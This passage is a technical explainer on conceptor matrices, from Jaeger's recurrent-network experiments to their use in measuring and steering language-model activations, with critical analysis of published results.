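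Neither version improved on plain alignment, so the true axes of Σ_V gave no measurable benefit for this task. The experiment did not test Park and colleagues' claim that independent concepts are perpendicular. Acharya and colleagues also used a separate matrix for each language rather than one for the whole vocabulary, and they computed each matrix around zero and with a ridge term.

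## Conceptors: using the ellipsoid as a filter

A conceptor is a matrix, computed from an activation cloud, that uses the cloud's ellipsoid as a filter. When it multiplies a vector, the parts along the ellipsoid's wide axes pass through and the parts along its narrow axes shrink. Whitening, by contrast, shrinks the wide directions and magnifies the narrow ones.

### Selecting a pattern in a recurrent network

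Conceptors come from research on recurrent neural networks, whose neurons feed their outputs back into one another, so each state of the network depends on the one before. In *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, Jaeger (2014) connected 100 neurons at random and fed the network four input signals in turn. Two were sine waves with periods of about 8.8 and 9.8 time steps. The other two were slightly different versions of a random pattern that repeats every five steps.

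Each time step gives one activation vector, and the vectors from each signal formed a cloud with its own shape. The clouds from the five-step patterns filled only five dimensions, while those from the sine waves extended into all 100, but with variance that fell roughly exponentially from one axis to the next.

Jaeger then adjusted the connections so that the network could continue any of the four signals without input. If such a network runs freely, its behaviour is unpredictable, because the connections hold all four signals at once and nothing selects among them. A conceptor C makes the selection when it filters the state at every step:

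x(n+1) = C tanh(W x(n) + b)

Here x(n) is the state at step n, W contains the connections, b is a constant vector, and tanh keeps each activation between −1 and 1. With each signal's conceptor in place, the network reproduced that signal with a mean squared error below 0.0001 for the sine waves and at most 0.004 for the five-step patterns, so the ellipsoids differed enough to separate even the near-identical pairs. Blending the two sine conceptors, and extrapolating beyond them, produced waves with periods from about 7.5 to 11.9 steps, although the network had learned only periods of 8.8 and 9.8 steps.

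Jaeger's informal companion paper, *Conceptors* (2014), describes a filter that passes components along the ellipsoid's "thick" dimensions and suppresses those along its "flat" ones. The network's loop applies this filter at every step, so a small error along a flat dimension keeps shrinking instead of building up. A language model has no such loop between its layers, so a conceptor inserted at one layer filters each vector only once.

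### The conceptor formula

A projection, which keeps some axes and deletes the rest, could also serve as a filter. But the cloud of a sine wave extends slightly in all 100 directions. Projecting onto all of them changes nothing, and any smaller number of axes is an arbitrary choice. Jaeger instead uses the matrix C with the lowest value of

E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

where E is the average over the cloud and ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term is small when C leaves the cloud's vectors unchanged, and on its own it would make C the identity matrix. The second term is small when C has small entries, and on its own it would make C zero. The aperture α sets the balance between them.

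To find the minimum, let R be the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. The derivative of the cost with respect to C is −2(I − C)R + 2α⁻²C. Setting it to zero gives

(I − C)R = α⁻²C

R = C(R + α⁻²I)

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

On a principal axis where R has eigenvalue λ, multiplying by R stretches by λ and the inverse divides by λ + α⁻². The conceptor therefore has the same axes as R, with eigenvalues

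c = λ / (λ + α⁻²)

Every c lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the points of a sphere of radius 1 by C gives an ellipsoid with half-lengths equal to the values of c, which lies inside the sphere. Papers on conceptors usually draw this ellipsoid, which has the orientation of the cloud but not its size.

Unless we subtract the mean first, a cloud far from the origin gives a conceptor that passes the direction of its mean most readily.

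The formula also connects conceptors to Mahalanobis distance. Rearranging it gives I − C = α⁻²(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, and therefore

xᵀCx = ‖x‖² − α⁻²d²

where d is the Mahalanobis distance of x, measured from zero with a ridge term of α⁻². Among vectors of the same length, the conceptor gives the highest score xᵀCx to those with the smallest distance. The filter and the distance use the same information about the cloud.

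### Aperture and quota

The aperture α sets how much spread a direction needs for the conceptor to pass it. When a direction's eigenvalue λ equals α⁻², the conceptor passes exactly half of the component along that direction. The table shows the effect on a three-dimensional cloud whose R has eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0.01. The quota is the average of the conceptor's eigenvalues, which Jaeger interprets as the fraction of the space that the cloud occupies.

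| Aperture α | Half passes at λ = | c for λ = 9 | c for λ = 1 | c for λ = 0.01 | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

With α = 0.1, the filter shrinks every direction. The first value of c is about eight times the second, close to the 9 to 1 ratio of the corresponding eigenvalues of R, because a conceptor with a very small aperture is roughly α²R. With α = 10, the filter leaves the first two directions almost unchanged, even though one has nine times the spread of the other. The quota rises from 0.03 to 0.83 for the same cloud, so a quota is hard to interpret without knowing the aperture.

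Changing the aperture has the same effect as rescaling the activations. Making every activation ten times as large multiplies R by 100, which gives the same conceptor as multiplying the aperture by ten. Jaeger took the name from photography, because the light reaching the film is proportional to the square of the aperture.

Apertures from different networks are therefore not comparable. For four chaotic signals stored in a network of 500 neurons, Jaeger got the best results with apertures between 630 and 1,000. Postmus and Abreu found that an aperture of 0.1 performed best, or within 10% of the best, in all their steering experiments on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. An aperture of 0.1 halves the component along a direction where λ is 100, while an aperture of 1,000 does so where λ is one millionth. Part of this gap must come from scale, since activations in Jaeger's network never exceed 1 in absolute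 value. The same problem arises between layers of a single language model, because residual vectors tend to grow with depth.

Jaeger also proposed choosing the aperture for a recurrent network using the attenuation, which is the share of the signal's squared size that the conceptor removes while the network runs. As the aperture grew, the attenuation fell to a minimum and then usually rose again, and the network reproduced its signals best near the minimum. The chaotic signals lost their detail when the aperture was too small, and the network became overexcited when the aperture was too large. Apertures within a range of about one order of magnitude worked well.

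### NOT, OR and AND

Conceptors can be combined using operations that resemble those of logic. Jaeger defines each operation by its effect on R, with the aperture set to 1. Then c = λ / (λ + 1), so λ = c / (1 − c).

NOT replaces R with its inverse, so wide directions become narrow and narrow ones wide. An eigenvalue λ becomes 1/λ, and the new conceptor has eigenvalue (1/λ) / (1/λ + 1) = 1 / (1 + λ), which equals 1 − c. Therefore

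NOT C = I − C

OR merges two clouds by adding their matrices:

C₁ OR C₂ = (R₁ + R₂)(R₁ + R₂ + I)⁻¹

AND follows from De Morgan's law, which defines "a and b" as "not (not a or not b)". The two inner NOTs invert the matrices, OR adds the inverses, and the outer NOT inverts the sum, which leaves (R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹)⁻¹. The inverse of a conceptor is I + R⁻¹, so the inverse of the combined conceptor is I + R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹, or C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I. This gives

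C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Suppose C₁ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 along the horizontal and vertical axes, and C₂ has 0.5 and 0.9. C₁'s ellipse is wide and C₂'s is tall.

| | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.9 (λ = 9) | 0.5 (λ = 1) |
| C₂ | 0.5 (λ = 1) | 0.9 (λ = 9) |
| NOT C₁ | 0.1 (λ = 1/9) | 0.5 (λ = 1) |
| C₁ OR C₂ | 0.91 (λ = 10) | 0.91 (λ = 10) |
| C₁ AND C₂ | 0.47 (λ = 0.9) | 0.47 (λ = 0.9) |

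OR gives a circle that surrounds both ellipses, while AND gives one that fits inside both. C₁ is a wide ellipse, so NOT C₁ is a tall one.

OR passes slightly more than the larger of the two eigenvalues, and AND passes slightly less than the smaller. OR passes more because it adds the two matrices, whereas pooling two clouds of equal size would average them. The average λ here is 5, so a conceptor computed from the pooled cloud would have eigenvalues of 0.83. Multiplying the aperture by √2 would make the pooled result match OR.

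For the same reason, some laws of ordinary logic fail. "C or C" and "C and C" should both equal C, but an eigenvalue of 0.5 becomes 0.67 under OR with itself and 0.33 under AND with itself. "C and not C" should be zero, but the same eigenvalue again becomes 0.33. De Morgan's laws and double negation still hold, and the order and grouping of terms joined only by OR or only by AND make no difference.

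The failures mentioned so far disappear when every eigenvalue is 0 or 1, which makes the conceptor a projection. The distributive law, which Jaeger also lists as failing in general, can fail even for projections. Suppose three projections map onto three different lines through the origin of a plane. The second OR the third gives the whole plane, so the first AND that result is the first line. But the first AND the second gives only the origin, as does the first AND the third, so combining those two results with OR also gives only the origin. The laws of Boolean logic all hold only when the conceptors are projections that share their axes.

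### Checking the formulas at other apertures

Language-model experiments rarely use an aperture of 1. The formulas for OR and AND still hold if both conceptors share the same aperture, after replacing I with α⁻²I in the OR formula above. NOT is different. I − C remains correct, but in terms of R it becomes

I − C = R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + α²I)⁻¹

The exponent changes sign because the negation of a conceptor with aperture α behaves like a conceptor of the inverse matrix with aperture 1/α. Jaeger's rules for changing the aperture imply the same thing.

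Postmus and Abreu print this expression with α⁻² and equate it with I − C, but the two are equal only when α = 1. At their preferred aperture of 0.1, I − C scales a direction with λ = 9 by 0.917, leaving it almost unchanged, while the printed expression scales it by 0.001, nearly removing it. They also omit the two inner NOTs from De Morgan's law, although their final formula for AND is correct. Their experiments use only AND out of these operations, so the misprints may not have affected the results.

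Their list of eigenvalues also wrongly assigns c = 1 whenever λ = 1. At α = 0.1, the correct value is 0.0099. The list closely matches Jaeger's rule for changing the aperture of an existing conceptor, but that rule starts from an eigenvalue of C, which cannot exceed 1, rather than an eigenvalue of R.

### NOT does not erase

With a finite aperture, I − C only shrinks directions, so it doesn't completely delete what the cloud represents. Razdan and Balamurugan computed conceptors for seven behaviours, such as flattery and humour, in three language models. At an aperture of 0.05, the largest eigenvalue across all 21 conceptors was 0.17, so I − C kept at least 83% of every direction. None of the 21 had an eigenvalue above 0.5 at an aperture of 0.1, four did at 0.2, and all did at 2.

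The filter also did not hide the behaviour from a linear probe. New probes trained on the filtered activations were as accurate as probes trained on the original ones, unlike those trained after LEACE. I − C has an inverse, so a probe can compensate for the shrinking with larger weights. Razdan and Balamurugan add that a conceptor computed from examples of one behaviour describes how those examples vary, and that its calculation is not designed to identify what separates them from examples of the opposite behaviour.

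### Memory and recognition

Jaeger used the three operations to store signals in a network one at a time. The OR of the stored signals' conceptors describes the space already in use, and the NOT of that result describes the space still free. Storing a new signal changes the connections only within the free space. In a network of 100 neurons, the quota of the combined conceptor rose with each new signal, unless the signal was an exact copy of an earlier one. The network stored fifteen signals successfully. The sixteenth brought the quota to 0.99, and the network could not reproduce that signal, but it could still reproduce the earlier ones.

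In a second demonstration, Jaeger used conceptors to recognise speakers. Nine men had recorded the same vowel sound, and he computed a conceptor for each man from a ten-neuron network's responses to 30 of his recordings. For each man, a new recording received a positive score for fitting his conceptor and a negative-evidence score for fitting NOT (any of the other eight). Averaged over 50 random networks, classifying 370 test recordings by the positive score alone produced 8.4 errors, by the negative evidence alone 5.9, and by their sum 3.4. The best methods of the time made between 4 and 10 errors. The recordings were short and noisy, so the approach does not depend on perfectly repeating signals.

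### Early uses with language

The first applications of conceptors to language filtered word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, learned from large amounts of text. Here the cloud has one point for each word in the vocabulary. In 2018 Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath found that the cloud's widest directions largely reflect how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning, and they recommended deleting a few of these directions.

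Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018), in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, replaced the deletion with I − C, which shrinks each direction by an amount that depends on its spread. For Word2Vec vectors, deletion removed the top three axes and left the fourth untouched, whereas the conceptor shrank each successive axis gradually less. On two tests that compare the similarity of word vectors with human judgements, the filter improved scores by up to 18.9% and 28.3% over the original vectors. They also report consistently better results than with deletion.

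They computed the conceptor only from words that appear at least 200 times in a 2015 copy of Wikipedia. They did this to save time, but it also improved the results, possibly because rare words have poorer vectors. Here the wide directions were the ones to suppress, while in Jaeger's network they carried the signal, so the width of a direction does not by itself show whether it is useful.

In 2019 Saket Karve, Lyle Ungar and João Sedoc used I − C to reduce bias in word representations, computing the conceptor C from words associated with that bias. The same year, Tianlin Liu and colleagues used OR to update a filter for sentence vectors as new collections of text arrived. Postmus and Abreu cite later work that removed bias from BERT and GPT, and two studies that used conceptors to extract networks of related concepts from language models.

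Extracting concepts relies on ordering conceptors by how abstract they are. Jaeger calls conceptor B more abstract than conceptor A if B passes at least as much as A in every direction, or equivalently, if B is A OR some other conceptor. The "fruit" ellipsoid should then enclose the "apple" ellipsoid, but whether it does depends on how we build the fruit cloud. If we pool texts about ten fruits equally, a direction in which only the apple texts vary keeps a tenth of its original spread, so the "apple" ellipsoid sticks out of the "fruit" one. Combining ten separate conceptors with OR avoids this because OR does not divide the spread by ten.

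### Measuring concepts in language models

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues used conceptors to measure how language models represent three concepts: sentiment, political leaning and depression. For each concept, they ran 100 pairs of sentences with opposite meanings, such as a positive and a negative one, through the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-3B. They then computed one conceptor per layer from the uncentred activations of all 200 sentences.

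The sum of a conceptor's eigenvalues gives the effective number of directions it passes. The table shows this sum at an aperture of 10, averaged over layers.

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 196.4 | 197.7 | 188.7 |
| Political leaning | 197.3 | 197.9 | 191.5 |
| Depression | 197.8 | 198.3 | 193.8 |

The order is the same in all three models, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret it as a sign that depression is a more complex concept than sentiment. But a matrix computed from 200 vectors has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues, and nearly all of them are so far above the threshold of 0.01 that each counts as almost 1.

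A cloud with no structure would give just as high a sum. For 200 vectors drawn from a spherical Gaussian cloud in 2,304 dimensions, the number in Gemma-2-2B, the sum would be about 199.8 with a variance of 1 in every direction and about 196.3 with a variance of 0.05. The apparent dimension therefore depends on the number of sentences, not on the concept. Small differences between concepts remain, but in Gemma-2-9B the most and least complex concepts are only 0.6 directions apart, and more varied wording in the depression sentences could produce a gap of that size. If the measurement were repeated with 400 sentences and the sums rose towards 400, that would confirm that they don't measure the concepts.

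### Quota and the choice of layer

The quota may still help to choose a layer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained linear probes on separate collections of labelled text and used AUC to measure how well the probes detected each concept at every layer. They then correlated this score with the quota across layers. The numbers in brackets are the correlations for a simpler measure, the share of R's total on its ten longest axes.

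| Test collection | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.86 (0.88) | 0.91 (0.71) | 0.84 (0.08) |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 0.88 (0.82) | 0.90 (0.72) | 0.89 (0.04) |
| TweetEval (sentiment) | 0.83 (0.92) | 0.94 (0.63) | 0.90 (0.17) |
| Hyperpartisan News (political) | 0.71 (0.95) | 0.95 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.08) |
| Reddit posts (depression) | 0.85 (0.72) | 0.93 (0.50) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
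| Clinical collection (depression) | 0.15 (0.56) | 0.77 (0.49) | 0.07 (0.30) |

Most of the correlations are high. The quota clearly beats the simpler measure on the two larger models, except on the clinical collection with Qwen, but does worse on four of the six collections with Gemma-2-2B. The correlations in the last row may be low because the probes scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on the clinical collection at every layer, which left little for any measure to predict.

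The highest correlation, 0.96, is less impressive than it looks. Correlation ignores the size of differences, and the probes scored between about 0.96 and 0.99 on the Reddit posts at every layer, so even the worst layer would have been nearly as good as the best. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so the quota and the probe score both change smoothly with depth. Two smooth curves can have a high correlation without any direct connection, and the usual significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat the layers as independent.

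The scale of the activations may also contribute, because at a fixed aperture the quota rises when a layer's vectors get longer, even if the cloud's shape stays the same. Growth in vector length with depth can't be the whole explanation, because the quota for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B peaked in layers 3 to 10. Rescaling every layer's activations to the same average length before computing the quota would show how much of the correlation depends on the cloud's shape.

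### Pooled clouds and the difference of means

The usual steering vector for a concept is δ, the difference between the mean activations of its two poles. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much of δ's squared length lies within the span of the ten longest axes of R. For sentiment on the Gemma models, the axes of the pooled cloud captured at least 95%, while the axes of either pole alone captured about 10%. Depression on Gemma gave similar results. The gap was smaller for political leaning, and on Qwen the pooled cloud captured less.

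Pooling itself largely explains this. When the two poles have equal numbers of sentences, the law of total covariance gives

R = W + mmᵀ + ¼δδᵀ

where W is the average covariance within the poles and m is the overall mean. The last term adds a quarter of the squared length of δ to the spread along δ. Suppose the poles are 10 units apart in a direction where each has a variance of 1. Pooling raises the variance there from 1 to 26. If the tenth-longest axis has a variance of 5, the direction of δ is now among the top ten, although it was nowhere near them within either pole. The cloud of a single pole has no such term, so we should not expect its longest axes to capture δ.

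A better baseline than one pole would be to split the sentences in the same pooled cloud into two groups at random. The difference between the group means would then reflect only chance. On average, the ten axes would capture about the same share of that difference as of the pooled cloud's variance. If that share were 70%, a score of 95% would be a modest gain over a random split.

The 95% does not support Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' conclusion that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding a vector can. Adding δ moves every activation towards the same pole, but multiplying by C can only rescale what an activation already contains. An activation with no component in the directions that C passes therefore gains none. A pooled conceptor also treats the two poles alike, because C(−x) = −Cx.

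### Overlap between concepts

The last measurement compares two concepts by the ten longest axes of their clouds. The overlap is the average squared cosine between the two sets of axes after matching them as closely as possible. It is 1 if both sets span the same ten-dimensional space and 0 if every axis in one set is perpendicular to every axis in the other. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found overlaps of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 between political leaning and depression, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. They describe the first two as low and attribute the third to the emotional content that sentiment and depression share.

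Two random ten-dimensional spaces in 2,304 dimensions would overlap by about 10/2,304, or 0.004. The measured values are far higher, but part of the excess probably has nothing to do with the concepts. Because R is uncentred, the mean shared by all text is likely to be a long axis of every cloud. Each shared axis out of ten adds 0.1 to the overlap, so two would account for nearly all of the 0.19 and 0.20. The 0.34 would need more than three, which is consistent with sentiment and depression having something further in common. Subtracting the general mean, or measuring the overlap between two sets of unrelated sentences, would separate the overlap common to all text from the overlap due to the concepts.

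The low overlaps are also weak evidence of what NOT removes. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues infer that NOT sentiment preserves at least 80% of the structure of the other two concepts. By the same arithmetic, depression would keep only 66%. Both figures weight the ten axes equally, but the shared mean may account for most of the activations' squared length, and NOT sentiment would shrink that mean heavily. They also cover only ten axes, while a sentiment conceptor with an aperture of 10 passes nearly 200 directions almost completely, and its NOT suppresses all of them.

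Samples this small cause a different problem for AND, whose formula needs inverses that these conceptors do not have. Jaeger's general definition covers such cases by keeping only directions that lie in the span of both clouds. Two 200-dimensional spaces in 2,304 dimensions normally meet only at the origin, so the exact AND of two such conceptors is zero, however closely related the concepts are. Any other result depends on how the calculation approximates the missing inverses. Giving both conceptors an inverse in Gemma-2-2B would take at least 2,304 sentences per concept.

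## Steering a model with the shape of a cloud

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The usual method adds one vector to every activation, which moves a cloud without changing its shape. Conceptors and other matrices can also stretch, shrink or turn a cloud, and several trials have found that they steer better than addition. But most of these trials changed the centre, scale and shape of the cloud together, so the change in shape may not be what improved the steering.

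### Adding, rescaling and mapping

Addition replaces an activation vector h with

h′ = h + βv

where v is the steering vector and β sets its strength. Every activation moves equally far in the same direction, so the cloud's mean moves by βv and its covariance matrix stays the same. Steering with a conceptor C uses

h′ = βCh

Multiplying an activation by βC scales its component along each of the conceptor's axes by βc, where c is that axis's eigenvalue. The gain β compensates for the shrinking caused by C. With β = 2, components along axes with c above 0.5 grow, and those along axes with c below 0.5 shrink. The cloud's mean μ becomes βCμ, and its covariance matrix Σ becomes β²CΣC.

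Suppose the conceptor C has eigenvalues of 0.9 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and β is 2. Multiplying by βC moves the activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1) apart, to (1.8, 0.2) and (−1.8, 0.2). Adding the vector (2, 0) instead would move both to the right, to (3, 1) and (1, 1).

An affine map, h′ = Ah + b, can both reshape the cloud, through the matrix A, and move it, through the vector b. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys all three operations. Its examples of affine steering include changing the facts a model associates with a person or thing, and converting a steering vector from one model for use in another.

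### Moving one ellipsoid onto another

Suppose one cloud comes from ordinary answers, with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and another from answers that show some behaviour, with mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. Many affine maps carry the first ellipsoid onto the second. We could whiten the first cloud, rotate it by any amount, and then stretch it to fit. Optimal transport picks the map that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For two Gaussian clouds, that map is

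h′ = μ₂ + A(h − μ₁)

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

If the two ellipsoids have the same principal axes, A scales deviations along each axis by the ratio of the second cloud's standard deviation to the first's. Suppose the first cloud is centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second is centred on (10, 0), with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The map divides horizontal deviations by 3, doubles vertical ones, and shifts everything 10 units to the right, so (3, 1) becomes (11, 2). The average squared movement is 10² + (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 105. Rotating the first ellipse by 90 degrees before fitting it to the second would give the same final mean and covariance, but an average squared movement of 115.

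If the covariance matrices are equal, A is the identity matrix and the map just adds μ₂ − μ₁, the difference of means. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) treats this result as a justification for the usual steering vector, and equal covariances as its hidden assumption. When the two covariances differ a lot, addition is no longer the best map.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that the smallest affine edit that hides a concept from every linear readout only has to match the means of the two groups. A non-linear classifier could still tell the groups apart by their shapes, so the paper also gives an edit that matches the covariances. When the clouds are Gaussian, this edit is the transport map above. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so a mismatch in shape could affect its output.

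The full map has two practical weaknesses. First, it divides by the standard deviations of the first cloud, so errors in the narrow axes of a small sample directly affect A. Second, if the clouds are not Gaussian, matching their means and covariances does not make them the same. For example, points on two crossing lines can have the same mean and covariance matrix as a round Gaussian cloud, in which case the map would leave the lines unchanged.

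In 2025 Pau Rodríguez and colleagues introduced Linear-AcT, which avoids large matrices by transporting each coordinate separately. It can correct each coordinate's mean and variance, but not how coordinates vary together. For example, the two four-point clouds with variances of 5 and covariances of 4 and −4 have the same values in each coordinate, so Linear-AcT would change nothing. To map the first cloud to the second, the full map would divide deviations along the rising diagonal by 3 and multiply those along the falling diagonal by 3.

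How well this partial match works depends on the task. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared Linear-AcT with adding the difference of means on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For personality traits, Linear-AcT scored higher on Llama (82.9 against 75.2) and Qwen (81.6 against 77.2), and the two methods were about level on Gemma. For emotions, Linear-AcT did worse on all three models, scoring 50 to 52 against 59 to 79. Linear-AcT also edits several layers, while the difference of means edits only one, so its higher personality scores can't be attributed to matching the variances alone.

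### Word tasks

Postmus and Abreu ran the first trial of conceptor steering in language models, using GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on simple word tasks. They reported that conceptors worked better than adding a task's average activation. On compound tasks built from pairs of simple ones, combining two conceptors with AND worked better than combining two steering vectors.

The comparison used each method's best result from a grid search over its settings. A conceptor has an aperture to tune as well as a strength and a layer, so it had more chances to reach a high score.

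It is also unclear which property of the cloud helped. Postmus and Abreu computed the conceptor without subtracting the mean, so when the mean is long, the conceptor readily passes the component along it. If nearly all activations have a positive component in that direction, as Cao and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B, then stretching the component has much the same effect as adding a vector. Part of the conceptor's advantage could therefore come from the centre of the cloud. Steering with a conceptor computed from μμᵀ alone would show how large that part is.

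Razdan and Balamurugan made a similar comparison on three newer models and six word tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses. The conceptor matched or beat addition in 14 of the 18 cases. But at each layer they tried 24 combinations of aperture and gain for the conceptor, and only one strength for addition. They also counted an answer correct if the next token began with the first three letters of the expected word, which is easier than producing the whole word.

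The same operation made longer answers incoherent in a separate study by Razdan and Balamurugan. They applied h′ = βCh at every token while the models answered questions, using conceptors for seven behaviours such as flattery and humour. An automated judge gave the answers a coherence score of 0 out of 100 for every behaviour in every model, at gains of both 1 and 2. A conceptor computed from 100 vectors deletes everything outside the space they span, which has at most 100 dimensions, while these models have between 1,536 and 4,096. The word-task experiments read only one token of output and edited only the last token of the prompt, so the later layers could still draw on the unedited vectors of the other tokens.

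### Sentiment, politics and depression

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had more success with full answers. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with the pooled conceptors described earlier. They tried two operations. Replacement is h′ = βCh, and interpolation is

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

Interpolation multiplies each direction by 1 − β(1 − c). With β = 0.6, a direction the conceptor passes completely keeps its full size, one it blocks completely keeps 40%, and the rest fall in between.

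Steering can change the answers a lot. When asked whether people should value sentiment or logic more, the unsteered Gemma-2-2B answered logic, and the model steered with the sentiment conceptor answered sentiment. When asked what it loved most about its family, the unsteered model answered that it had no family, while the steered model described family camping trips and holiday baking. Both changes are towards emotional content in general rather than positive feeling, as we would expect from a conceptor built from both positive and negative sentences.

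The main measure was the win ratio, the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier scored the steered answer higher than the unsteered one on the target concept. In an initial test with 50 prompts, the conceptor reached 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers of Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.50 to 0.62 for two additive methods. These figures are too favourable to the conceptor, because the researchers chose each method's best setting at each layer using the same 50 prompts. They tried 63 combinations of aperture and strength for the conceptor, but only four strengths for each additive method. If steering did nothing and the scores were independent, the best of 63 settings would reach about 0.67 by chance, and the best of four about 0.57.

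A test on 500 new prompts avoids most of this problem.

| Model and concept | Conceptor | Addition | Difference from neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, depression | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B, political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
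| Gemma-2-9B, depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The conceptor performed best in every comparison, with a clear lead on sentiment and on political leaning in the larger model. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the other leads are less certain.

### An unusual baseline

The additive methods in this comparison were weak baselines. "Addition" adds the mean of all 200 sentences, most of which probably reflects what any text has in common. The second method subtracts the mean of random, neutral sentences from that pooled mean. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call this difference of means, a name that usually refers to δ, the mean of one pole minus the mean of the other. If the poles have means m + δ/2 and m − δ/2, pooling them gives m and cancels δ. The second method's vector therefore contains the direction that separates positive from negative sentences only by coincidence.

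They chose it to strengthen a concept without favouring one pole. In an appendix, they also tested the usual sentiment vector and its reverse on Gemma-2-2B. Judging by the scores, an answer wins by moving further towards the pole of its own prompt.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Adding positive mean minus negative mean | 0.64 | 0.16 |
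| Adding negative mean minus positive mean | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The conceptor has the best average, 0.62, when we use one setting for every prompt. Addition would average 0.68 if we could choose the vector's sign to suit each prompt. The conceptor's advantage here is that we can use it without knowing which pole a prompt belongs to.

The table also illustrates why addition can move an answer from one pole to the other but a conceptor cannot. A conceptor only rescales what an activation already contains, so it strengthens whichever pole is already present.

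A multiple-choice test on political opinions shows this strengthening. Each question offered a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and two neutral ones. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the right-leaning one 22% and a neutral one 8%. With the political conceptor, it chose the left-leaning answer 84% of the time, the right-leaning one 16% and never a neutral one. When the prompt described the model as a Republican, it chose left 50% of the time and right 44% without steering, and 54% and 46% with the conceptor. In both cases the conceptor made the model's answers more political, but it did not consistently shift them towards one side.

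### Broken outputs

Strong steering can make a model repeat itself until it reaches its output length limit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues called a combination of settings degenerate if the answers it produced were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones.

| Method | Degenerate combinations |
|---|---|
| Addition | 58% |
| Difference from neutral text | 30% |
| Conceptor, replacement | 38% |
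| Conceptor, interpolation | 13% |

They emphasise the contrast between 13% and 58%, which compares the gentler conceptor operation with the harsher form of addition. Replacement failed more often than adding the difference from neutral text. Interpolation was also less effective, with a median win ratio for sentiment on Gemma-2-2B of 0.40, compared with 0.52 for replacement. A typical interpolation setting therefore made the answers worse than no steering.

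The percentages also depend on which strengths are in the grid. The additive methods went up to β = 5, and adding five times the mean activation moves a cloud several times its own distance from zero. Removing that setting would probably lower the rate for addition, even though the method would be the same. A fairer test would compare how often each method fails at settings that produce the same change in the target concept.

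The researchers suggest that interpolation is stable because it keeps activations within the region where the model's own activations lie. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that interpolation keeps part of the activation along every direction, so later layers still receive the information that replacement would delete.

### Combining conceptors

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and NOT with another set of multiple-choice questions. Each question offered one answer that fitted both of two concepts, one answer for each concept alone, and a neutral answer. The table gives the average probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the intended answer under each method's best setting.

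| Operation | Intended answer | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment AND NOT political | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

AND raised the intended answer by 0.05 for abortion and LGBTQ rights and by 0.06 for politics and sentiment. They had expected it to work better for the first pair, because the ten longest axes of its two clouds overlap by about 0.50, compared with 0.19 for the second pair. The small samples may be why it did not, since the exact AND of two conceptors computed from so few sentences is normally zero.

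The evidence for AND NOT is better. Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights raised the abortion-only answer more than the abortion conceptor did alone (0.27 against 0.25), and it lowered the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. The shape of the second cloud appears to have helped by identifying what to suppress. But the comparison did not include a vector computed by subtracting the LGBTQ mean from the abortion mean, which might do the same.

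### Testing the matrix separately from the centre

A 2025 manuscript by Steven Abreu, Joris Postmus and colleagues extended conceptors to affine steering. According to Razdan and Balamurugan, the manuscript's maps include centring and can amplify chosen directions. Centring lets a conceptor reshape a cloud around the cloud's mean instead of around zero, but some or all of the map's effect could then come from the centring itself.

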